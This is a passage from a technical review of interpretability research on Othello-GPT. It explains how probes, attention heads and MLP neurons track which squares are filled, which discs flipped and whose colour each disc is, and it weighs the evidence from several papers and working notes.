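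Yuan and Søgaard compare models with each other rather than probing individual squares. They take the last-layer activations of two models on the same games, learn a linear map from one set to the other, and measure how closely the two sets match after mapping. The cosine similarities range from 69% to 97% across the pairs of models, where 100% is a perfect match. These percentages aren't comparable with the share of squares that a probe gets right. Two models could match well because both encode the step number and which squares are filled, which are easy to track, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

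The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games each. For those trained on random games, the top choice was an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% after training on the full set. High similarity therefore doesn't require an accurate board.

### Reading the previous board

Inheritance requires the old board to be available at the new step. In the small-board model, which plays on 36 squares, linear probes at the new step can recover the board as it stood before the latest move. They are almost as accurate as the probes for the current board, which identify the owner of a filled square 99.1% of the time partway through layer 5.

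Four rules would be enough to turn the old board into the new one. They describe both boards from the viewpoint of the player now about to move, so "yours" always means the discs of the player who has just moved:

1. A disc that was yours is still yours, because a move never flips the mover's own discs.
2. A disc that was mine and has just flipped is now yours.
3. A disc that was mine and has not flipped is still mine.
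4. An empty square is now yours if the move landed on it, and otherwise it is still empty.

After the opening D3, C3, C4, white moves next, so black discs are "yours" and white discs are "mine". Before C4, the discs on D3, D5 and E4 were yours and those on C3, D4 and E5 were mine. The first rule keeps D3, D5 and E4 as yours. The second changes D4 from mine to yours, because C4 flipped it. The third leaves C3 and E5 as mine, and the fourth makes C4 yours. The result is the correct board.

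Since the viewpoint stays the same, the unflipped discs keep their labels, and the update formula from the first section loses the minus sign in front of the old label:

new label = old label − played − 2 × flipped

It is tempting to conclude that the model holds the old board and applies these rules to it. But the equation works just as well in the other direction:

old label = new label + played + 2 × flipped

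A linear probe can do this addition. If the activations at a step contain the current board, the latest move and the discs it flipped, each in linear form, then a linear probe can also read out the previous board, whether or not the model uses it. The latest move is the input at that step, and linear probes also find the flipped discs in the larger Othello model, as a later section explains. Reading out the previous board therefore adds little to what the other probes already show.

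A probe could get most squares right without any information about the flips. The two boards differ only in the new disc and the discs it turned over. A move that flips three discs changes four squares, so 32 of the 36 squares on the small board, or 89%, stay the same. The probe can also mark the newly filled square as empty, which brings it to 33 correct squares, or 92%.

A fair baseline for the previous board would follow Garg's method and predict that board from the current board and the latest move. Only accuracy above this baseline would need explaining, and the only extra information it could reflect is which discs had flipped.

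The order in which the boards become readable would be better evidence of whether the model updates an old board. If it does, there should be a layer at which the old board is readable at the new step but the new board is not yet. Similar accuracy for both boards doesn't show this order. The limited number of layers also rules out applying the four rules strictly step by step, which would take 31 layers for a game on the small board.

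Both boards could also be readable if the model rebuilds the board or assembles it in stages. A successful linear probe shows that a board is present in an accessible form at a given step, but not how the model computed it.

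## How does the model know which squares have been played?

Probes can't settle how the model arrives at a finished board, but one part of the board is simple enough to trace through the weights. A square outside the centre is filled exactly when its name has come up in the move list. Nobody can play the same square twice, so for any such square q after t moves this is a plain sum:

filled(q) = [move 1 is q] + [move 2 is q] + … + [move t is q]

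Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. After the moves D3, C3 and C4, the sum is 1 for those three squares and 0 for the other 57. The order of the moves makes no difference, and no bracket depends on another. The calculation doesn't use colours, flips or any earlier board.

An attention head already computes a weighted sum over the steps so far, so one layer should be enough to work out which squares have been played. Nanda and colleagues therefore expected to find this computation in the heads of layer 0. A model could instead copy the filled squares from the previous step and add the new one, but that would again need one layer per move.

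### From a move's name to a filled square

The vector that stands for a move's name at the start of its step is called its embedding. A head in layer 0 that attends to that step multiplies the embedding by a value matrix V and an output matrix O, the two halves of its OV circuit. For a move m and a head h, the result is:

played(m, h) = Emb(m) · V(h) · O(h)

This is the played feature for m, as head h writes it into later steps. It depends only on the weights, so Nanda and colleagues could calculate it without running the model on a game. They compared it with the direction that their linear probe associates with "m is empty", using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 squares was −0.862. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size,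 so this is far from chance. (The formula picks out one head per square, presumably the one with the strongest match, so the figure needn't hold for all eight.)

The model therefore seems to represent an empty square by little more than the absence of a signal that it has been played. It doesn't have to compute that a square is empty, because each square counts as empty until an attention head writes that a player has moved there.

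The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones fits this account, rising from 76.8% before the heads of layer 0 to 98.9% right after them. The lower figure requires no knowledge of the earlier moves. Someone who knew only the move number and the latest move could call all other outer squares empty up to move 30 and filled from then on. If every outer square were equally likely to fill at each stage of the game, that guess would be right 77% of the time.

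To see what the heads do during games, Nanda and colleagues chose a move, such as A4, and collected partial games that contained it. They then made corrupted versions by replacing A4 with a different move that kept the game legal. The comparison used 4,569 sequences. For each head in layer 0, they projected the output onto the "A4 is empty" direction, converted the result to a probability, and compared the clean and corrupted games. Different heads showed a change depending on who had played A4, because some heads attend only to one player's moves. A square is filled whoever played it, so the model needs heads for both players' moves, and their outputs add up in the residual stream.

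### Recent moves and older ones

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* follows the same signal through individual games and finds that, for the newest move, it comes from different components than for the other moves. Its first example is B3, which a player fills at move 30 of a test game. At the steps before and after move 30, the output of the layer 0 heads shows whether B3 is filled. At step 30, the signal comes from the embedding and the MLP instead. A single neuron out of the layer's 2,048 fires at that step and pushes the residual stream away from "B3 is empty". In other games, the same neuron fires at the step when B3 is played.

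The note reports one such "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 outer squares. A neuron qualified if its contribution was more than 100 times the average neuron's and it made no large contribution at other steps of the game. The author checked by hand, in 20 games, that the neurons matched their squares. Almost all of a detector's input comes from the embedding of the move at its own step, so the neuron merely converts the move's name into a signal that the square is no longer empty. It is unclear why the model needs a neuron for this, since the embedding could point away from "empty" by itself. The author guesses that the model has spare capacity and stores the fact twice.

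The separate route may also explain most of the errors that remain after attention. The probe's 98.9% accuracy leaves an average of 0.7 wrong squares per board, but it was measured before the MLP, where the newest disc's neuron adds its signal. Missing only that disc, on 70% of boards, would produce the same score. A breakdown of the errors by square would show whether this is what happens.

Information about earlier moves has to travel between steps. In the table, head 0.2 means head 2 in layer 0, with both numbers counted from zero.

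| Move to mark as filled | Component | Evidence in the note |
|---|---|---|
| the latest | embedding and move detector neuron | traced for all 60 squares, checked by hand in 20 games |
| one move before | head 0.2 | traced, checked by hand in 20 games |
| two moves before | head 0.3 | traced, checked by hand in several games |
| three or more before | heads 0.0 and 0.7 for odd distances, head 0.6 for even ones | conjecture |

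Head 0.2's output at step 31 of the example game can be split by the step each part came from. Nearly all of the push away from "B3 is empty" came from step 30, when B3 was played. The head attends mostly to the previous step, and its OV circuit turns that step's embedding into the played feature. Head 0.3 does the same with the step two before the current one.

Two observations support the conjecture about older moves. First, in all eight heads of layer 0, the OV circuit produces a spike for a given square only at the step where a player filled it, so any of the heads could carry the signal. Second, heads 0.0, 0.6 and 0.7 attend to every second move, back to the start of the game. The author did not check whether these heads carry the signal for moves three or more steps back.

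Nanda and colleagues' comparison partly fills this gap. They list heads 1, 3 and 8 as attending to one player's moves and heads 4 and 7 as attending to the other's. The model has eight heads per layer, so their count must start at one. In the note's numbering, these are heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the same five that the note identifies. (The note's summary names 0.5 instead of 0.6, probably by mistake.) But the comparison doesn't separate recent moves from old ones, and the note doesn't test whether the model loses track of a square when a head or neuron is switched off.

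Treating recent and old moves differently has a practical advantage. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it computes an average rather than the plain sum in the formula above. If a head spread its attention evenly over 58 earlier moves, each would get a weight of 1/58, and the mark for any one square would be weak. Covering only every second move doubles the weight to 1/29. Heads 0.2 and 0.3 can mark the two squares they cover much more strongly.

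The remaining heads in layer 0 also carry information about which squares are filled, at least in one case. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a neuron in layer 0 that fires when A4 is the latest move and its neighbour B4 is still empty. The embedding of A4 pushes the neuron towards firing. If B4 was played earlier, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry a large negative signal from that move, which stops the neuron from firing. In 50 test games, it fired in exactly the five where A4 came before B4. When it fires, it suppresses a neuron in layer 1 that would otherwise mark a line of discs next to A4 as "yours". So by the end of layer 0, the model has the list of filled squares and has already used part of it to prepare a decision about colours.

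### A second lookup for D5

In the small-board model, probes also find the empty squares after the first round of attention. Yet head 5 in layer 2 (L2H5) recomputes whether D5 is empty. More than half of the variance in its output lies along the direction for that square.

The head's weights make it attend strongly to the step where D5 was played, and its OV circuit then writes that D5 is filled. If D5 hasn't been played yet, the head attends by default to the first step of the game, and the OV circuit writes that D5 is empty.

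It is unclear why the model uses most of a layer 2 head for information already available from layer 0. The lookup may give a stronger signal, because an averaging head divides its attention among many old moves, while L2H5 can put most of its attention on the one step that matters, however long ago it was. But this doesn't explain why D5 gets such a head. The head may also be redundant. Switching it off and measuring the accuracy of the board and of the predicted moves would be a simple test.

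L2H5 also shows that a head in a later layer can link steps without passing on any of the old board. By layer 2, the earlier steps contain partial boards that a head could read, but L2H5 finds D5 using only the name of the move made at each step and a marker for the first step, both of which were there from the start.

### What a single layer can do

A model with only one layer has no partial boards to read, because its heads operate once, when each step contains only the embedding of its move and a vector for its position in the sequence. Such a model must compute any board from the raw moves, so it can be used to test whether a transformer can rebuild the board from moves alone. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* covers models with one to eight layers and either one or eight heads per layer, all trained on more than 20 million random games.

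*Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a longer report by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang on the same project, sets out the mathematics of a single attention layer. Once the attention weights are fixed, the layer is linear, so each earlier move adds its own contribution regardless of the other moves. These contributions are enough to list the filled squares. The MLP can then combine them, for example to mark D4 as flipped when C4 is the latest move and both D4 and E4 are filled. But no attention head follows the MLP, so if it works out a flip, the result can't be passed to a later step, where another flip may depend on it.

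The researchers found that linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty score about the same after the first layer whether the model has one, four or eight layers. The score is 90.8% in the eight-layer model, so the board read from a one-layer model should be about 91% correct. The next table covers the eight-layer model layer by layer, starting from the first. Its last column assumes that 47% of squares are empty, the average over a full game, and that every error is a wrong colour on a filled square.

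| After layer | Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board | Colours right on filled squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 5.9 | 83% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 90% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 97% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 0.6 | 98% |
| 5 to 7 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 99% |

One round of attention is nearly enough to work out which squares are filled, so most of what the later layers add must be about colours. A single layer already gets about 83% of the colours right, compared with 65% for Garg's no-flip summary.

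The one-layer model's board is no more accurate than the one at layer 0 of an eight-layer model, even though layer 0 might leave errors for later layers to correct and the one-layer model can't. About 91% may therefore be close to the limit of what one layer of this size can learn from raw moves, though training rewards these models for predicting moves and only indirectly for an accurate board.

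Each layer up to layer 5 removes a little under half of the remaining errors, after which the improvement stops. *From States to Dynamics* reports the same plateau in Li and colleagues' original model, with accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after layers 5, 6 and 7. This steady decline in errors fits staged assembly, but rebuilding could also produce it if each step used its extra layers to work through the raw moves by itself.

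The rate of legal moves overstates how well the shallow models track the board. Across 29,500 predictions from 500 validation games, the smallest model, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the other four models scored between 98.6% and 99.9%. A model can get six squares wrong and still predict a legal move, because it only has to find one move that is likely to be legal. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model may play by memorisation without using its internal board, since edits to that board failed to steer its moves. They add that a one-layer model can only be edited at its last layer, where edits had little effect in deeper models as well.

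They also examined the OV circuits of a one-layer model with eight heads and found no structure. The eigenvalues, which indicate whether a head tends to write the same vector it reads, were positive about as often as negative, as in a random matrix. This is compatible with the circuit in the eight-layer model, because the test could miss a head that reads the name C4 and writes "C4 is filled" in an unrelated direction. Nanda and colleagues found the pattern by comparing the head's output with a probe direction.

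## How does the model work out which discs a move flipped?

A list of filled squares doesn't show whether a disc has changed colour since it was placed, so the model also needs to track which discs each move flipped. To test whether Othello-GPT records these flips, Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish squares whose discs the latest move had flipped from all other squares. The direction the probe learns for a square is that square's flipped feature.

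Plain accuracy is a poor measure for such a probe. When black plays C4 in the opening D3, C3, C4, only D4 flips, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would be right on 63 of the 64 squares. Nanda and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines two fractions:

precision = flips correctly found / squares the probe calls flipped

recall = flips correctly found / all discs that flipped

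F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0% for a probe that never predicts "flipped" and 100% for a perfect probe. The table's third column converts F1 into the number of mistakes (missed flips plus false alarms) per 100 flips the probe correctly identifies. The last column comes from the same paper's mine/yours probe.

| After layer | F1 for flips | Mistakes per 100 flips found | Wrong squares per board |
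|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.76% | 68 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 85.75% | 33 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 91.62% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 94.82% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 96.44% | 7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 97.13% | 6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 96.82% | 7 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 96.30% | 8 | 0.3 |

(As with the mine/yours scores, the column that the paper labels x⁰ almost certainly belongs after layer 0.)

Up to layer 3, each layer removes 40% to 50% of the mistakes in both columns. We would expect this if identifying colours more accurately helped the model identify flips, and vice versa. But the evidence is weak because the two probes partly read the same thing. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours", so the probe for flips can use the colour. In part of his analysis in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar removes the "yours" component from the flipped direction to separate the two.

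Nanda and colleagues call the flipped feature "an unexpected encoding". The model has too few layers to work out each board by adding the latest flips to the previous one, which would be the obvious reason to record flips. But subtracting the feature during a run changes the predicted moves, so the model does use it. One possible use is to work out a disc's colour without any finished board. Under the last-touch rule, a later step can do this if it can look up which earlier moves placed or flipped the disc.

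### Three moves on one line

He and colleagues traced a single flip through their six-layer model. They used dictionary learning, which trains a small extra network to describe the output of each attention layer and each MLP as a weighted sum of features from a list of 1,024. Many features have a simple meaning. One in the layer 0 MLP is active when the latest move is on c-1 and flips the disc to its right, and another is active when the same move flips the disc to the top right. The MLPs of layers 1 to 3 contain similar features, so the model seems to detect flips in several layers.

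In the paper's example, white plays b-4 on move 8 and flips the black disc on c-3. (Letters name the rows, and the columns count from 0. Some of the paper's captions name other squares, but its board diagram shows these.) The line runs diagonally from b-4 through c-3 to d-2. White had taken d-2 on move 6, and black had taken c-3 on move 7. By the end of layer 1, a feature called L1M379 is active at step 8 and marks c-3 as white.

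To find out what activates this feature, He and colleagues divided up the input to the neurons behind it. A neuron in an MLP receives a total input z, which is a sum of amounts z₁, z₂ and so on from lower-level features. Its output is z × σ(z), where σ(z) works like a valve that is nearly closed for strongly negative inputs and nearly open for strongly positive ones. They held the valve at its actual setting and credited each feature with its share:

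contribution of feature k = zₖ × σ(z)

The three largest contributions to L1M379 came from features in the output of the layer 0 attention heads. Each corresponds to one of the three moves on the line, and He and colleagues conclude that particular heads also add the colour of the disc. The layer 1 MLP then acts as an AND gate, which is active only if all its inputs are. If the inputs a, b and c are each 1 or 0, a single neuron could do this by subtracting a threshold:

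AND(a, b, c) = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

If white is on b-4, black is on c-3 and white is on d-2, then c-3 has flipped and the result is 1. Otherwise, the result is 0.

The gate infers each disc's colour from who *placed* it. This is reliable for c-3, because black placed it one move earlier and white hadn't moved since, so it was still black. It is less reliable for d-2, because black's move on c-3 came after d-2 was placed. If that move had turned d-2 black, the three discs would have been placed in the same order by the same players, but c-3 would not have flipped through d-2. Layer 0 heads read only the names of moves and their positions in the sequence, so the gate would need evidence about further squares on the line to exclude this case.

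He and colleagues present the circuit as an example from one game and do not claim to understand the model in general. They did not test whether L1M379 stopped activating when the three features were switched off. They compared their crediting method with a more direct one that changes the inputs of an MLP. For each of 180 MLP features, they listed the five most important inputs according to each method. The average overlap, the number of shared inputs divided by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists, was 0.68.

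The crediting method can also miss circuits that rely on silencing a neuron, because when a lower-level feature shuts a neuron down, the formula gives that feature a contribution close to zero. The best-known flip neuron in Li and colleagues' model depends on this kind of silencing.

### A neuron that goes by filled squares

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found that this neuron, L1N421 (number 421 in layer 1), follows a simple rule. If a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are also filled, the neuron pushes the board estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the colour of the player who has just moved. Singh and colleagues cite this rule as a leading example of rule-like behaviour.

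The four squares run in a straight line inward from the edge. D4 and the next square along, E4, hold discs from the start. Once B4 and C4 are filled, the line has no gap between A4 and E4, so there is a fair chance that the new disc has trapped at least one other disc.

The move A4 increases L1N421's activation, partly through the name of the move itself and partly through the layer 0 neuron that detects it. L1N421 also depends on whether B4 has been played. L0N377, the layer 0 neuron from the previous section, fires when B4 is empty and suppresses L1N421. If someone has already played B4, L0N377 doesn't fire, so L1N421 can fire.

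A working note on this neuron describes the fifth move of a test game, where the estimate for C4 changes from "mine" to "yours" between layers 0 and 1. The rule accounts for 20% to 25% of that change. Other components account for the rest, even though the example was chosen to illustrate the rule.

The rule misfires because it goes by filled squares and ignores their colours. Suppose black plays A4:

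| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Discs that flip on this line | Squares wrongly pushed to black |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | B4 and C4 | none |
| white, black, white | B4 | D4 |
| black, white, black | none | C4 |
| black, white, white | none | C4 and D4 |

(In the last two rows, A4 has to trap discs along another line to be a legal move.)

The guess is still useful. If all 16 colour combinations of the discs on B4, C4, D4 and E4 were equally likely, the push would be right at least 94% of the time for B4, 69% for C4 and 56% for D4. The combinations aren't equally likely in real games, but the push should still be right more often for discs closer to the new one, because there are fewer ways for them to stay unflipped.

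*From States to Dynamics* describes L1N421 as a neuron that fires after a flanking move, meaning one that traps opposing discs, though it is more precise to say the move *may* have trapped them. When the neuron pushes the model's estimate of who owns B4 or C4 the wrong way, the model needs more layers to reach the right owner, but it usually does. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues saw similar reversals in many games. The estimate for a square often switches back and forth in layers 0 to 4, then settles around layer 5. Some of this switching may come from the measurement, because the probe used to read every layer was trained on layer 6.

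### A bag of heuristics or a parallel algorithm?

From findings like these, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues guess that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Individual rules are often wrong, but their contributions add up and the errors mostly cancel. The researchers do not rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm.

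A commenter on their post objected that any algorithm looks like a collection of local rules once it runs in parallel. For example, a circuit that adds two long numbers in a few steps consists of simple gates that each handle a few digits, and no single gate looks like addition. Likewise, a processor runs a short program that checks the Othello rules in a loop as a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, there would be no order to reveal the loop.

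The objection is partly persuasive for Othello, because the exact flipping rule is itself a long list when written out. Each case consists of a square to play on, a direction and a number of trapped discs, with one of the mover's own discs at the far end. The 60 playable squares on the standard board give 960 such cases, fewer than half the 2,048 neurons in one layer of the model. A few lines of code could generate all the cases, but an MLP can't reuse one rule at different places on the board, so even the tidiest algorithm would need separate neurons for separate lines.

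Finding many local rules therefore can't settle the question. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list. For flips, that would require the same kind of rule on every comparable line, with conditions that get the colours right. L1N421's conditions don't get the colours right. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues add that its rule does not carry over to other places on the board, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem. The rule works because D4 and E4 are always filled, and only eight lines on the board lead straight from an edge to a pair of centre squares in this way. The other seven are the place to look for its counterparts.

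The two views may also differ less than their names suggest. An exact rule needs exact colours, which the model doesn't yet have in layer 1 because they depend on earlier flips. A rough rule may be the best any algorithm can do at that depth.

### Keeping only the flipping neurons

Maar tested a stricter version of the idea in 2025. He had noticed neurons that seemed to carry out exact flips. One of them, L1N1411, fires when a player fills any of three squares on a diagonal and so traps the discs between that square and C2. In one example, the attention heads of layer 1 had marked D3 as "mine", and this neuron then marked it correctly as flipped and "yours". (Maar's square numbers start from 0.)

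Maar wrote out all the flipping rules. Each rule specifies a "yours" square, a direction, and a run of one to six "mine" discs before that square that have to flip. Over 10,000 games, he compared each neuron's average activation when a rule applied with its average when the rule did not, and assigned the neuron to the rule if the difference was more than 0.17. The model's activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so a difference this large suggests that the neuron is on when the rule applies and off otherwise. Most rules had few or no neurons, but some had a great many, especially in later layers.

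For a given move, Maar then worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons assigned to them, and replaced the activation of every other neuron in the layer with its average. If the assigned neurons compute which discs were flipped, the flipped probe's output after the layer should be the same as in a normal run. He scored only the squares where the layer changes the probe's output. As a baseline, he replaced the activations of all the layer's neurons with their averages.

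Keeping the assigned neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers. The better results there are hard to interpret, because many neurons in those layers were assigned to a rule, so the test left much of each layer intact.

Maar had expected the experiment to succeed, and he lists several reasons to be cautious about the result. The threshold for assigning neurons could have been stricter. The code may also contain a bug, because he had thoroughly checked the set-up on only one example, involving L1N1411, where it worked. In hindsight, he would first have checked whether the neurons for some randomly chosen rules behaved as expected. He calls the result "mild evidence" against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and notes that he tested a very specific set of rules.

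The result is evidence mainly against exact rules in the early layers. L1N421 probably would not qualify cleanly as the neuron for any of Maar's rules, because it responds to filled squares of either colour. A layer of such rough rules would also depend on neurons that counteract others, and his test replaces most of those neurons' outputs with averages. If the effects of many imperfect neurons normally cancel out, keeping only a few of them can easily give worse answers than keeping none.

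### How many neurons follow rules?

Singh and colleagues searched for rules without deciding in advance what they should look like. They trained one decision tree per MLP neuron to predict its activation. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is empty, with a prediction at the end of each branch. Each branch could have up to four questions, drawn from a set of 320 facts: the three possible states of each square, which square the latest move filled, and which discs it flipped.

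They measured each tree by R², the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that the tree accounts for. In layer 5, the trees scored above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The neurons that fit a short rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where many respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. There are far fewer of them in layers 0 to 4, where the model works out most of the board.

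Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their trees suggest. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of three squares that would each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern. Then they compared games in which only that pattern made the move legal with control games in which only the other pattern did.

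| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target pattern, outer 48 | Control, outer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern than for the other. Singh and colleagues put the effect at roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, but the ratio depends on the measure. It is about 2 for the average drop and 10 for the most demanding test on the outer 48 squares. Even in that test, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their original probability, so the model must have other ways to recognise that they are legal, as Singh and colleagues also conclude.

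The trees explain less about flips than these figures suggest, because "G2 was flipped" is one of their inputs. A tree may show that a neuron fires when G2 flips, but not how the model worked out that G2 flipped. A neuron can also fire at a flip without recording it. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched a flip on G2, two wrote "G2 is yours" into the residual stream, while the other two did something else involving G2. Maar's test could have the same problem, since he sorted neurons by when they fire and not by what they write.

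To establish that a move trapped three discs, a tree without the flip labels would have to check the new disc, the three trapped ones and the disc at the far end, which is one more condition than the four-question limit allows. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss neurons with conditions this long. The low share of rule-like neurons in the early layers could therefore reflect long rules or rough ones that only work in combination.

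### How a rough flip becomes a reliable one

Extending the opening to D3, C3, C4, C5, B5 shows how later layers can correct an early guess. White's C5 at move 4 flips C4 and D5. A first pass can find both flips from the colour each disc had when it appeared on the board.

Black then plays B5, and the same method fails on two lines at once:

| Line from B5 | Original colours | Flip suggested by them | Colours after move 4 | What flips |
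|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, D5, E5 | white, black, white | C5 | white, white, white | nothing |
| C4, D3 | black, black | nothing | white, black | C4 |

Both mistakes occur because the original colours leave out the flips at move 4. A second pass that includes those flips gets the colours of C4 and D5 right, along with the flips of B5. A longer chain of dependent flips could need more passes, but most flips don't need the full chain. Some can be worked out from the filled squares alone, and others, like those at move 4, from the original colours.

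No one has traced this game through the model, but the circuits found so far fit the pattern. L1N421 uses only filled squares. The AND gate in He and colleagues' model also uses the colours of the players who placed the discs. L1N1411 appears to distinguish "mine" from "yours" along its diagonal, and it comes after attention heads that have just updated the colours. The flipped probe makes 68 mistakes per 100 correct flips after layer 0, but only 6 after layer 5. Early flips are therefore best understood as guesses from partial evidence, which the model revises as its estimate of the board improves.

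This order is hard to reconcile with strict inheritance, in which the model works out the flips from a finished board. The model marks many discs as flipped in layers 0 and 1, when even the probe for the current board still gets three to six squares wrong. Rebuilding remains possible, at least for the early guesses, because L1N421 and the AND gate need nothing from earlier steps except the moves and who made them. Correcting B5 at step 5, however, requires accounting for the flips at move 4, which the model could either work out again from the moves or read from step 4, where it may already have found them.

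## How do attention heads combine earlier steps into current colours?

An MLP reads only its own step, so attention heads have to first bring in the colours that earlier moves gave the discs around B5. Many of these heads attend to only one player's moves, as do some of the layer 0 heads that mark filled squares.

Here, a mine-head is a head that attends to the moves of the player about to move, at steps t − 1, t − 3 and so on. A yours-head attends to the opponent's moves, at steps t, t − 2, t − 4 and so on. (Nanda and colleagues appear to name them the other way round, since the heads they list under "my" moves attend at even distances.)

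*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorts the heads of an eight-layer model by type:

| Layer | Mine-heads | Yours-heads | First or latest moves only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 0% | 12.6% |
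| 6 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 28.8% | 49.5% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 49.2% | 24.2% |

Each head makes up 12.5% of a layer's heads, so percentages that aren't multiples of 12.5 presumably come from heads that fit one type in some games and another in others.

Heads that attend to one player's moves make up at least 75% of the heads in each of layers 1 to 5, but only about a quarter in layers 6 and 7. The model's representation of the board stops getting more accurate at about the same depth, so these heads are most common where the model is still working out the colours. In early layers they attend to moves from the whole game, and in later layers only to the most recent ones.

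These figures may not be independent of the other findings. The paper says its researchers trained their own model, but the head numbers in its table match those that Nanda and colleagues and Maar report for Li and colleagues' network, including a single head in layer 4 that attends to the latest moves. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to match this closely, so the table may well describe Li and colleagues' network.

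The alternating pattern also appears in a one-layer model. Its heads operate before any step has worked out colours, so the pattern can only help to show who *placed* each disc. Finding a mine-head in a deeper model therefore doesn't prove that the head carries colours between steps.

### Copying and reversing

The pattern is useful because "mine" and "yours" swap at every move. If a disc hasn't been flipped and nobody has passed in the meantime, a head can copy the disc's label from an even number of steps back, but must reverse a label from an odd number of steps back. However, a head's OV circuit treats labels from every step the same way. In the opening D3, C3, C4, the disc on E5 stays white, but its label is "mine" at step 1 and "yours" at step 2. If a single head at step 3 gave both steps equal weight, the two labels would cancel out and the head would provide no information about the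 disc.

Separate heads for the two players solve this problem. At step 3, a yours-head copies "mine" from step 1, and a mine-head reads "yours" at step 2 and reverses it. Both correctly write "mine".

| State of the disc at the earlier step | A mine-head should write | A yours-head should write |
|---|---|---|
| mine | yours | mine |
| yours | mine | yours |
| just placed or flipped | mine | yours |

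The last row follows from the last-touch rule because each type of head attends to only one player's moves. A head can therefore turn a played or flipped feature directly into a colour, even if the square's label wasn't yet settled at the earlier step.

### How a head tells the players apart

He and colleagues looked for the source of this pattern in their six-layer model. Before a head assigns its weights, it computes a score for each pair of steps. If x and y are the vectors at the current and the earlier step, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, then:

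score = x Q Kᵀ yᵀ

Both vectors are sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each step. The researchers could therefore list the pairs that contribute most.

They did this for a mine-head in layer 1, using its attention from step 14 to step 13. At step 13, the most important features were the order embedding (the vector for a step's place in the sequence) and two layer 0 features that indicate a move by white. At step 14, they were the order embedding and a layer 0 feature that indicates a move by black. The head thus gives a high score when the two steps belong to different players, based on both move order and features for the colour of the move.

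This explains a single score, but the weight a step receives also depends on the scores of all the other steps. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't cover this dependence. They also don't discuss passes. After a pass, a head that relied only on move order would attend to the wrong player's moves.

The small-board model offers some further evidence that the order signal lasts. The original order embeddings are no longer recognisable in its residual stream by layer 2, but a probe still detects first, last, odd and even steps with 100% accuracy from the middle of layer 0 up to layer 6. The model seems to discard most of the exact order and keep what its heads need to tell the players apart.

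If heads weight earlier steps mainly by their order, the weights should be similar in every game. Maar measured them over 200 games and found an average variance of 0.0007, which means a typical deviation of about 0.026. That is small compared with a weight of 0.3, but when thirty steps share a head's attention, the average weight is itself only about 0.03. The weights are therefore nearly constant in absolute terms, though those on distant steps may still vary a good deal relative to their size.

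*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* reports similarly constant attention in the three layer 0 heads that signal whether B4 is filled.

A head with constant attention weights can't select the step at which a particular disc last flipped, so the network has to give that step more influence in some other way.

### Colours from three steps

He and colleagues traced one case in which a head in layer 2 reads colours that layer 1 computed at earlier steps. In the game from the previous section, white plays b-4 on move 8 and flips the black disc on c-3. The researchers took L2A474, the most active feature in the output of layer 2's attention heads at step 8. This feature represents the colours of six squares around d-3.

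Attention outputs are simple sums once the weights are known, so each earlier feature has a definite share in L2A474:

contribution = a × w × (e · O V d)

Here a is the weight the head gives to the earlier step, w is the strength of the earlier feature, d is its direction and e is the direction that activates L2A474. V and O again form the OV circuit. The three largest contributions came from three different steps:

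| Step read | Feature | What it marks at that step | Head | Meaning at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, white moved | L1M179 | d-2 is white, yours | 5 | yours, copied |
| 7, black moved | L1M755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are black, yours | 2 | mine, reversed |
| 8, white moved | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are white, yours | 5 | yours, copied |

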